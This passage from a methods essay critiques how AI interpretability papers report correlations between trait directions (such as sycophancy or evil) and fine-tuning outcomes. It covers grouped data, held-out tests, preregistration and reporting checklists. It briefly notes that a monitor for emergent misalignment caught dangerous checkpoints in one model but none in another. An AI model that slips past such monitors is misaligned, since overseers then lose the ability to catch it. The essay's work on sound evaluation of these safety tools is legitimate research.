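The design also uses one set of 50 examples per trait for all three models. The 0.71 shows that the models respond similarly to these examples, which may be due to the trait or to something incidental in the text. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their examples contain cues about other traits. In a side experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on neutral answers written by other models. Its traits shifted toward the writer's for two of these models, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.71, but the correlation for a third was no better than chance. A second set of examples for each trait, written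 by a different model, would help separate the two explanations.

### Pairs of traits are not independent

The analysis of human personality covers 1,909 combinations of trained trait, measured trait and model, from 83 successful fine-tuning runs. Of these runs, 62 were meant to raise a trait and 21 to lower one, and each was measured on 23 other traits. Each model's results can be arranged in a table with trained traits as rows and measured traits as columns. Cells in the same row share a run, and cells in the same column share test questions and a starting score. With one row per trait, a table has 552 cells off the diagonal, each of which shares at least one trait with 89 others.

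Suppose that differences between rows account for 20 percent of the variance in both the predicted and the measured side effects, and differences between columns for 30 percent. Each cell shares its row with 22 others and its column with another 22. The rule used earlier for checkpoints, which multiplies the two quantities' within-group correlations, then gives roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{552}{1 + 22 \times 0.2^2 + 22 \times 0.3^2} = 143$$

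A correlation of 0.15 would have a p-value of about 0.07 instead of 0.0004.

Hunter and colleagues describe their intervals only as 95 percent bootstrap intervals and don't state what they resampled, which could greatly affect the intervals' width. If all 1,909 cells were independent, the interval around 0.32 would be about 0.28 to 0.36. If they carried only as much information as 24 independent points, it would be about −0.10 to 0.64. The right interval for a claim about new traits is probably wider than the first and narrower than the second.

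**Permuting whole traits.** A permutation test should keep the structure of the table. The researcher keeps the measured table fixed and shuffles the traits of the predicted table, using the same new order for rows and columns. If evil replaces humor as a trained trait, it also replaces humor as a measured trait. Repeating this many times shows what correlations chance can produce in tables with these row and column patterns. If there are several models, each shuffle uses the same order for every model's table.

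Treating pairs of traits as independent can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Zeng and colleagues steered one model along two trait directions at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 traits. In 40 pairs, both trait scores fell by more than 20 points compared with steering along one direction. None of these pairs included any of the three traits that the model already showed strongly without steering. If the pairs were independent, the chance of this would be about 6 in 100 million. But a test that shuffles whole traits can't give a p-value below about 0.001, because there are only 969 ways to choose three traits out of 19. That is still strong evidence of a pattern among these traits in this model. A general claim about traits that models show by default would rest on only three examples, and Zeng and colleagues suggest testing other kinds of traits and other models.

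Shuffling doesn't help if another sample is too small. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on nine mixtures of data and then fine-tuned them. They correlated the models' confidence on every pair of 20 benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning. The two sets of correlations had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, with a p-value below $10^{-32}$. This p-value matches a calculation that treats the 190 benchmark pairs as independent.

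Shuffling whole benchmarks would correct for the reuse of benchmarks, but not for having only nine mixtures. The models' confidence on a benchmark before fine-tuning correlated with their confidence afterwards at about 0.68 on average, so an accidental correlation between two benchmarks across the nine mixtures would partly survive fine-tuning. Even if no two benchmarks were really related, the two sets of correlations should agree at about $0.68^2 = 0.46$. Testing new mixtures is the only way to find out how much of the 0.73 is general.

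To get an interval for new traits, a researcher can draw 24 traits at random with replacement and take all the cells that connect them, except those that pair a trait with itself. A typical draw contains about 15 different traits. In principle the researcher should resample models too, but three are too few, especially when one is the base version of another. It is better to report each model separately and limit the claim to those three.

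**Mixed models.** These are regressions that treat some of their terms as random draws from a larger population. If $x$ is the predicted side effect of training trait $A$ on trait $B$ in model $m$, and $y$ is the measured one, a suitable regression is

$$y_{ABm} = (\beta + b_A + c_m)\,x_{ABm} + u_A + v_B + w_m + e_{ABm}$$

The terms $u_A$, $v_B$ and $w_m$ let the average side effect differ by trained trait, measured trait and model. The terms $b_A$ and $c_m$ let the slope differ by trained trait and model. With these slope terms, the uncertainty in the overall slope $\beta$ accounts for how the slope would differ for other trained traits and models. Leaving them out usually understates that uncertainty if the true slopes differ. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises adding such terms when an effect can vary within the groups, unless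 the regression fails to converge with them.

A mixed model can't make up for a lack of repeated observations. *DEPART* (2026) uses a mixed model to compare seven language models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages. With only one observation per combination of language model, benchmark and language, an effect specific to one combination can't be separated from noise, so the mixed model has no term for it. The same limit applies to Hunter and colleagues, who did one run per combination. A related mistake is to generate one response per prompt and attribute all the differences between responses to the prompts' wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this mistake to Clark's fallacy.

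### High correlations with large errors

A correlation can hold for new cases even when the predictions are inaccurate, because errors in level and scale don't affect it. If a method predicts trait scores of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the actual scores are 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, the correlation is exactly 1, but the predictions are 20 to 52 points too high. The root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, is 38 points.

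Rank correlations have the same limitation. When Hunter and colleagues used human personality to predict a sizable side effect, the measured effect was typically 0.63 times the predicted size. The same method predicted that training certainty would have almost no effect on agreeableness, but agreeableness fell by 2.2 standard deviations on their scale.

Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, report both correlations and errors. They wanted to predict a model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before paying for a full fine-tuning run. Their method combines 14 features of the dataset, such as its size and share of near-duplicates, with ten features of a trial of 100 training steps, such as how steadily the loss falls. They fitted it to part of a collection of more than 1,300 runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on the rest:

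| Basis for the prediction | Pearson correlation | RMSE (percentage points) | Predictions within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating the loss after 100 steps | 0.90 | 7.43 | 32.8% |
| Dataset features only | 0.99 | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| Trial features only | 0.99 | 3.38 | 55.6% |
| Results of smaller models | 0.99 | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| Dataset and trial features | 0.99 | 1.47 | 95.1% |

Four methods have the same correlation to two decimals, but their errors differ by a factor of more than two. The correlations are high partly because the runs vary widely. The published errors and $R^2$ values imply that accuracy had a standard deviation of about 17 points. If a developer were choosing between datasets whose results had a standard deviation of only 5 points, guessing the average would give an RMSE of 5, which is better than the loss extrapolation would do if its RMSE stayed at 7.43.

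Accuracy also matters most near the cutoff for a decision. Only 2.9 percent of the test runs scored above 70 percent on MMLU. With that cutoff, the full method selected 8.8 percent of runs for training, and those included 84 percent of the runs that scored above 70 percent. About 72 percent of the selected runs fell short, despite a correlation of 0.99. With a cutoff of 65 percent, only about 5 percent of the selected runs fell short.

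### Holding out whatever should be new

A test on new cases supports a claim only about the kind of case that was new.

| Held out for testing | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|
| One response | New responses from the same fine-tuned models |
| One dataset, with all its runs | New datasets of a similar kind, for the same traits and models |
| One trait, both as trained and as measured | New traits in the same models |
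| One model, with its close relatives | New models, for the same traits and datasets |

In case 2 of the earlier example, a line fitted to the evil and humor datasets predicts scores of 50, 55 and 60 for the three sycophancy datasets. The actual scores are 80, 70 and 60, so the line ranks the datasets in reverse order. The pooled correlation is 0.84, so this failure would be easy to miss without holding out a whole trait.

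It is hard to tell how new the test datasets in *TuneAhead* were. Luo and colleagues made many versions of public collections such as Alpaca and Dolly by taking subsets, selecting topics, adding wrong labels and generating similar examples. They then split the runs at random and don't mention grouping them by source, so a version of Alpaca with 10 percent wrong labels could be in the fitting set and one with 15 percent in the test set. The 95.1 percent figure is good evidence about new versions of familiar collections, but testing the method on an unfamiliar collection would require holding out everything derived from one source.

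The method's performance on new models is also unknown. Luo and colleagues repeated the study with 400 runs of Llama-3-8B and 450 of Qwen2-0.5B, and about three quarters of predictions were within 3 points. But they fitted a new predictor for each model, and they say this doesn't show that one predictor transfers to other models. Such transfer can fail, as when Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in one of two new models.

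The best predictor in Hunter and colleagues amounts to a test on a held-out model, since it uses only the results of the other two models. But it works only if someone has already fine-tuned those two on the same trait. Claude's forecasts were much less accurate but needed no training results, so they could also be made for a new trait.

Testing a rule on a new trait means fitting it without that trait's row and column. With 24 traits, this leaves 506 of a model's 552 cells for fitting and 46 for testing. The held-out trait may still resemble traits in the fitting data. Hunter and colleagues found that most of the 19 traits they analyzed fell into three groups, one of which contains narcissism, power-seeking and claims of superintelligence. Narcissism is therefore easier to predict if power-seeking is still in the fitting data. Holding out a whole group is a stricter test, but with three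 groups it gives only a rough estimate.

The leave-one-out check described earlier only recalculates a result without one case, so it doesn't test prediction. *PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual benchmark of how well models infer implied meaning, reports an interaction between a model's origin and the test language. The interaction stayed positive and significant whichever model the researchers removed, but they did not use the remaining models to predict the removed model's results.

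Developers often want to apply a method to a new model and new data at the same time, so a test of that use has to hold out both. With four models and five datasets, a researcher who tests on one of the 20 combinations must also exclude the seven others that share its model or dataset, which leaves 12 for fitting.

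## What should a trustworthy report contain?

Readers can judge whether a correlation is likely to hold for new traits, datasets or models only if the paper gives them enough detail. Take this invented abstract:

> A sycophancy direction predicts how sycophantic a language model becomes during fine-tuning ($r = 0.93$ across 240 checkpoints, $p < 10^{-100}$). Developers can therefore use trait directions to screen training data.

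### Recounting the 240 checkpoints

Suppose the methods section shows that the team fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on eight datasets, with three random seeds per dataset, and saved ten checkpoints per run. The 240 checkpoints come from only 24 runs, eight datasets and one model. The team calculated the correlation at all 28 layers and reported the highest. It also used the same LLM judge to find the direction and to score the answers.

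The interval around 0.93 depends on what counts as one observation:

| One observation is | Number | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| a checkpoint | 240 | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| a run | 24 | 0.84 to 0.97 |
| a dataset | 8 | 0.65 to 0.99 |

The abstract recommends a way to choose between datasets, so the right sample size is eight. But a wider interval around the 0.93 correlation doesn't solve the problem, because part of that correlation comes from training time. All the runs start from the same model, so projections and scores are both low at early checkpoints and tend to be higher at late ones.

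Comparing the datasets only at the end of training avoids this. Suppose the team does so, using a layer that an earlier study had chosen and scores from a second judge. Averaged over the three seeds, the results are:

| Dataset | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in projection | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Distance the average activation moved | 12 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 17 | 16 | 18 |
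| Sycophancy score | 20 | 35 | 25 | 30 | 50 | 35 | 55 | 50 |

The correlation between projection and score is now 0.82, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.97. If every run had moved in a straight line from a projection of 0 and a score of 10 to these final values, pooling ten evenly spaced checkpoints would give a correlation of 0.91. Pooling could therefore explain most of the gap between 0.82 and 0.93, and the choice of layer and judge could explain the rest.

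The team can test prediction by fitting a line based on the sycophancy direction to seven datasets and using it to predict the eighth dataset's score. Repeating this for all eight gives a root-mean-square error of 8.7 points, compared with 11.2 for a line based on the distance moved and 13.7 for guessing the average of the other seven scores. However, the sycophancy direction predicts better than the distance moved on only five of the eight datasets.

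The advice about screening training data has to go, because the projections come from models that the team had already fine-tuned. A better abstract would be:

> In one 7-billion-parameter model, datasets that moved activations further along a sycophancy direction also tended to make the model more sycophantic ($r = 0.82$ across eight datasets with three runs each, 95 percent interval 0.27 to 0.97). We used a layer chosen in an earlier study and a judge that was not used to find the direction. We then predicted each dataset's result from its movement along the direction, using a fit to the other seven. The typical error was 8.7 points out of 100, compared with 13.7 for guessing the average and 11.2 for predicting from how far activations moved regardless of direction. Eight datasets are too few to show that the sycophancy direction predicts better than this simpler measure. We did not test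 other traits, other models, or predictions made before training.

### What to report, and why

Some items are essential for every correlational claim, while others depend on what the paper claims or how the researchers measured behavior.

| What to report | Reason | When |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, and the traits, datasets and models it covers | Correlations across checkpoints, datasets and models can differ even in sign | Always |
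| The unit of analysis, and the number of traits, models, datasets, runs, checkpoints and responses | More measurements of the same run add little evidence | Always |
| Every layer, trait, judge and scoring rule tried, and every run left out | The best of many results is too high on average | Always |
| An interval that respects how the observations are grouped | Ignoring the grouping usually makes the interval too narrow | Always |
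| Separate results for each trait, dataset and model | Differences between traits alone can produce a high pooled correlation | Always |
| At least one null model | Random directions and randomized networks can also give high correlations | Always |
| Raw scores, labeled by prompt, checkpoint, run, dataset and model | Other people can regroup the data and repeat the analysis | Always |
| The judge's version, settings, full prompt and consistency over repeated calls | Scores can change with any of these | If an LLM judge scored behavior |
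| Human ratings of a random sample of responses | Judges can share errors with each other and with the direction | If an LLM judge scored behavior |
| A cheap rival predictor | Something simpler may work as well | If the claim is that the measurement is useful |
| Results on held-out cases | A fit to known cases can fail on new ones | If the claim is about prediction or new cases |
| Correlations between changes, or after removing trends | Any two quantities that drift will correlate | If the points are checkpoints of one run |
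| An intervention | A model's internals can predict a behavior without causing it | If the claim is causal |
| A margin for "no difference" | A nonsignificant result can come from too little data | If the claim is that two things are equal or unrelated |

Counting at every level can reveal unnoticed dependence. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026) had home-sensor records for 87 people in shared homes. The motion sensors belong to the home, so in all 43 homes with two records, both contained identical motion data. The researchers kept one record per home, which left 44. Fine-tuning datasets can overlap in the same way, for example if two of them draw on the same collection of questions.

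The interval should also cover every source of random variation that matters for the claim. In one comparison, Mahmood and colleagues first averaged over five training seeds and resampled only the households, which gave a difference of 0.0037 with an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075. When they resampled the seeds too, the interval ran from −0.0031 to 0.0128, so they reported no effect.

Krishnamachari recommends writing the rule for excluding runs before seeing any results, never excluding a run because of its outcome, and reporting how many runs the rule removed. If the exclusions change the main result, the paper should report that result with and without them. In trait research, this applies to runs that failed to change the intended trait and to responses that a judge labeled incoherent.

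Krishnamachari also suggests reporting the size of the effect in natural units first, then its interval, then the conditions under which it holds, and the p-value last. For a correlation, the effect in natural units is the slope or the prediction error. In the invented study, the slope is about 4.3 points of sycophancy per unit of projection.

### Writing the plan down first

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that after many psychology findings failed to replicate, the field adopted reforms such as preregistration, which means fixing the hypothesis and analysis in advance. For a study of trait directions, the plan would specify the traits, datasets, layer, judge, exclusion rules, number of runs and main test. It should also give the smallest result that would count as support.

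*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, October 2026), a reinforcement learning experiment, shows how this can work. It compared a network with memory to one without in a small grid world, where each had to find a red ball while seeing only the area in front of it. A pilot with three seeds had suggested that memory helps a lot.

Before the main runs, Reveron-Fonseca wrote a plan that named the networks, the task, the length of training and the rule for choosing 30 seeds. The software stored a hash of the plan, a short code that changes if the file is edited, and would not continue if the plan had been altered. The network with memory succeeded in 84.0 percent of episodes and the other in 58.9 percent. The network with memory did better on 29 seeds and tied on one. Three of the 30 seeds came from the pilot and reproduced its results exactly, so only 27 were new evidence. Reusing three seeds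 makes little difference in a set of 30, but it would matter in a set of five.

The second part of the study tested whether memory explained the original gap. Reveron-Fonseca built 64 new maps, settled the analysis plan, and only then tested the trained networks on the maps. Under the plan, the network with memory had to beat an equally large network that had no memory but received the current time step as an extra input, by at least 15 percentage points. The difference across 20 new seeds was 3.3 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 6.0 and a corrected p-value of 0.041. That is statistically significant by the usual standard, but it is below the 15-point threshold, so the verdict was "not supported". Most of the original gap came from the first network's ability to keep track of time, which helps on this task.

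The plan also affected the correction for multiple tests. It listed three main tests, and Reveron-Fonseca corrected for all three despite running only two. Correcting for two would have given a p-value of 0.021. Reveron-Fonseca added one comparison after looking at 46 of the first 80 runs, and the paper labels it exploratory and draws no conclusion from it.

One weakness is that Reveron-Fonseca didn't register the plan on a public platform. A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but outsiders need a public, dated copy to know when that was. The date is especially important for experiments on models, since a team can easily run one privately, look at the result, and then write the plan. Using seeds and datasets created after the public date makes that harder. Preregistration makes clear which analyses the researchers chose in advance, but it doesn't correct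 a biased judge or a missing null model.

### Choosing the number of datasets and runs

The plan should say how many observations the study will collect and why. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation $\rho$ at the usual 5 percent threshold, a study needs about

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}\right)^2$$

independent observations. For a correlation of 0.6, that is 20 datasets.

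When the number of runs is limited, using more datasets is usually better than using more seeds. Suppose a team can do 24 runs, the true correlation across datasets is 0.80, and chance differences between seeds make up 20 percent of the variance in trait scores from single runs. With eight datasets and three seeds each, the expected correlation is 0.77, with an interval from about 0.14 to 0.96. With 24 datasets and one seed each, it is 0.72, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.87. The second design lowers the expected correlation slightly but estimates it much more precisely. Repeating a few of the datasets with new seeds would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

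Seeds matter more when a study compares two methods, such as two ways of finding a trait direction, on the same runs. A common choice is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. If the methods are equally good, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so five pairs have $2^5 = 32$ equally likely patterns of signs. The two most extreme patterns are all positive and all negative, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Five paired seeds therefore can't reach 0.05 on this test, even if one method does better on every seed. Mahmood and colleagues, who used five seeds, note this limit and base their conclusions on intervals across people and households instead.

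With six pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, but correcting for several comparisons means more pairs are needed. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses seven seeds, for which the smallest p-value is 0.016. In one set of 24 comparisons, a Holm correction would raise even that value to 0.375. The paper discloses that the computing budget determined the number of seeds and doesn't claim that seven are enough. *GraphNetz* (2026), which presents a benchmarking tool for neural networks that process graphs, notes that the smallest p-value with ten seeds is 0.002. Ten of its 18 comparisons remained significant after correction.

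A paired $t$-test can give a p-value below 0.05 with five seeds, but only by assuming that the differences follow a bell curve, which five values are too few to check. Krishnamachari's tutorial approximates the number of seeds needed for such a test as $n \approx 8(s/\Delta)^2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If $\Delta$ is half of $s$, the study needs about 32 seeds. If $\Delta$ is a fifth of $s$, the formula gives about 200, although a graph caption in the tutorial gives nearly 80. The formula is right, and 80 seeds would detect such a difference less than half the time.

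The outcome measure can matter as much as the number of seeds. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points took 11 seeds when the outcome was the final success rate and 93 when it was a yes-or-no verdict on whether a network had learned the task. Re-evaluating the same saved networks changed that verdict for 8 of 30 runs. Researchers who label checkpoints "dangerous" or "safe" should therefore also analyze the underlying misalignment rate.

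### Showing that two things are equal

Some papers claim that two methods work equally well, or that a projection has no relationship with a trait. A nonsignificant result doesn't support either claim, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. In equivalence testing, researchers choose in advance a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. If the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$, the methods count as equivalent at the 5 percent level. The interval is 90 percent because the procedure uses two one-sided tests, each at 5 percent.

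*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) tests whether two ways of training an image model are equivalent, using two runs of each. The average AUROC was 0.702 for one method and 0.708 for the other, and the equivalence margin was 0.01. The 90 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, so the data were compatible with equivalence and with a substantial difference in either direction. In a simulation based on the observed variation between runs, two runs per method showed equivalence only about 3 percent of the time.

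If the methods are truly equal and single runs have a standard deviation of $s$, an 80 percent chance of showing it requires about

$$n = \frac{2s^2(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per method. With $s = 0.0080$ and $\delta = 0.01$ this gives 11, and a correction for small samples raises it to 12. If the true difference were as large as the observed one, the study would need about 42.

These numbers are only as accurate as the estimate of $s$, which here comes from four runs. Knopov and Shvai tested a more careful approach on a public collection of 1,000 image classifiers that differ only in their seeds. They estimated $s$ from a pilot of five runs per method, calculated how many runs they needed, and then drew new runs. The new runs showed equivalence 66 percent of the time instead of the intended 80, because pilots often underestimate the variation. Using the upper end of a confidence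 interval for $s$ raised this rate to 80 percent but increased the average total from 34 runs to 50.

The same applies to claims that a correlation is absent. With eight datasets, an observed correlation of zero has a 90 percent interval from −0.63 to 0.63. If the true correlation is zero, a researcher needs about 93 independent datasets to have an 80 percent chance of showing that it lies between −0.3 and 0.3. Most studies of trait directions are therefore far too small to show that a direction doesn't predict behavior.

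### What existing checklists leave out

Machine learning already has several reporting checklists. NeurIPS (2022), a machine learning conference, has authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "n/a" and say where the paper supports the answer. In *Paper information checklist*, a copy of the conference's form, "no" is acceptable with a good reason, such as that error bars would take too much computing. McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* includes the exact number of training and evaluation runs, a clear definition of each statistic, a measure of variation, the range of training settings tried, and the method for choosing the best ones. The *Reproducibility Checklist* from ACL, a language processing conference, has similar items.

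The invented abstract could satisfy all of these items on statistics by reporting 24 training runs, defining the Pearson correlation, and giving error bars from 0.91 to 0.95. The items don't require reporting which observations are related, what was treated as independent when calculating the interval, or how many layers were compared. They also don't cover the judge or null models.

*REFORMS* (2023) is broader, with 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning. These include questions about the population that a claim covers and possible dependence between training and test data. But *REFORMS* addresses research that uses models as tools, for example to predict a medical outcome, rather than research on the models' internals. It therefore has no items on LLM judges, randomized networks or the choice of layer.

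Krishnamachari's checklist for computing papers comes closest on statistics, with items on paired tests, corrections for multiple comparisons, held-out conditions, and cases where a method doesn't help. The unit of analysis is in a shorter list at the start of the tutorial but not in the final checklist. Neither list has an item on judges, null models or raw scores.

### Objections to a stricter standard

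Most of the essential items require no new training: stating the claim, counting the observations, listing the comparisons, recalculating the interval and releasing the scores. Measuring how a correlation varies between seeds does require it, and pretraining a frontier model 25 times would be too expensive. Researchers can also spend the same money differently. In the invented study, scoring only the final checkpoints would cut the judge's work by 90 percent, which could help pay for more datasets. If only one large model exists, the paper can make a claim about that model. Testing whether the result would hold in a new pretraining run at that scale is unaffordable, and repeating the work with small models gives only indirect evidence.

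Strict rules could discourage exploration, so the evidence a paper needs should depend on what it claims. Many useful ideas start with someone noticing a pattern in a handful of runs, and researchers should be able to publish that pattern without first testing it on 20 datasets. A paper can report that a projection and a trait score rose together in three runs, list what else the researchers looked at, and propose a test. Conferences can support such papers, as NeurIPS (2026) does with separate contribution types for early ideas and for negative results.

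The rewritten abstract is also harder to read because it is about four times as long as the original, but most of the detail can go into a table or an appendix. The shortest version that isn't misleading, "$r = 0.82$ across eight datasets in one model (0.27 to 0.97)", is only slightly longer than "$r = 0.93$ across 240 checkpoints".

Some researchers think statistics is the wrong place to look for rigor. *Standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) criticizes "statistics creep" in the NeurIPS checklist. The single question about error bars in 2021 seemed reasonable to Recht, but from 2023 the checklist also mentioned statistical significance. This criticism is partly right, because a checklist that rewards any error bar encourages people to report whichever one is easiest to calculate. A useful checklist item has to specify what the error bar measures.

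Interventions and practical success need statistical checks too, although some would say that a p-value adds little once steering along a direction reliably changes behavior or a monitor keeps catching dangerous models. A good intervention is better evidence for a causal claim than any correlation, but it still needs a comparison. In one study, 40 to 72 percent of random steering directions passed a filter for having an effect. A monitor's successes are also only a sample of how it performs. The monitor for emergent misalignment caught every dangerous checkpoint in one new model and none in another, so a developer who had tried only the first would have been much too confident. A long record of success would be excellent evidence if someone also tested the models the monitor didn't flag.

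Recht (2025) prefers a single rule in *Metascience of pull requests*: stronger norms of openness about code, data and models. Recht also agrees that preregistration is valuable but should not be compulsory. If journals and conferences could enforce only one item of the standard, releasing labeled raw scores would be a good choice, because readers could then recount the observations, recalculate the intervals and compare the datasets themselves. To learn how many layers or judges a team tried before choosing which to release, they would also need either the results for all of them or a plan with a public date.
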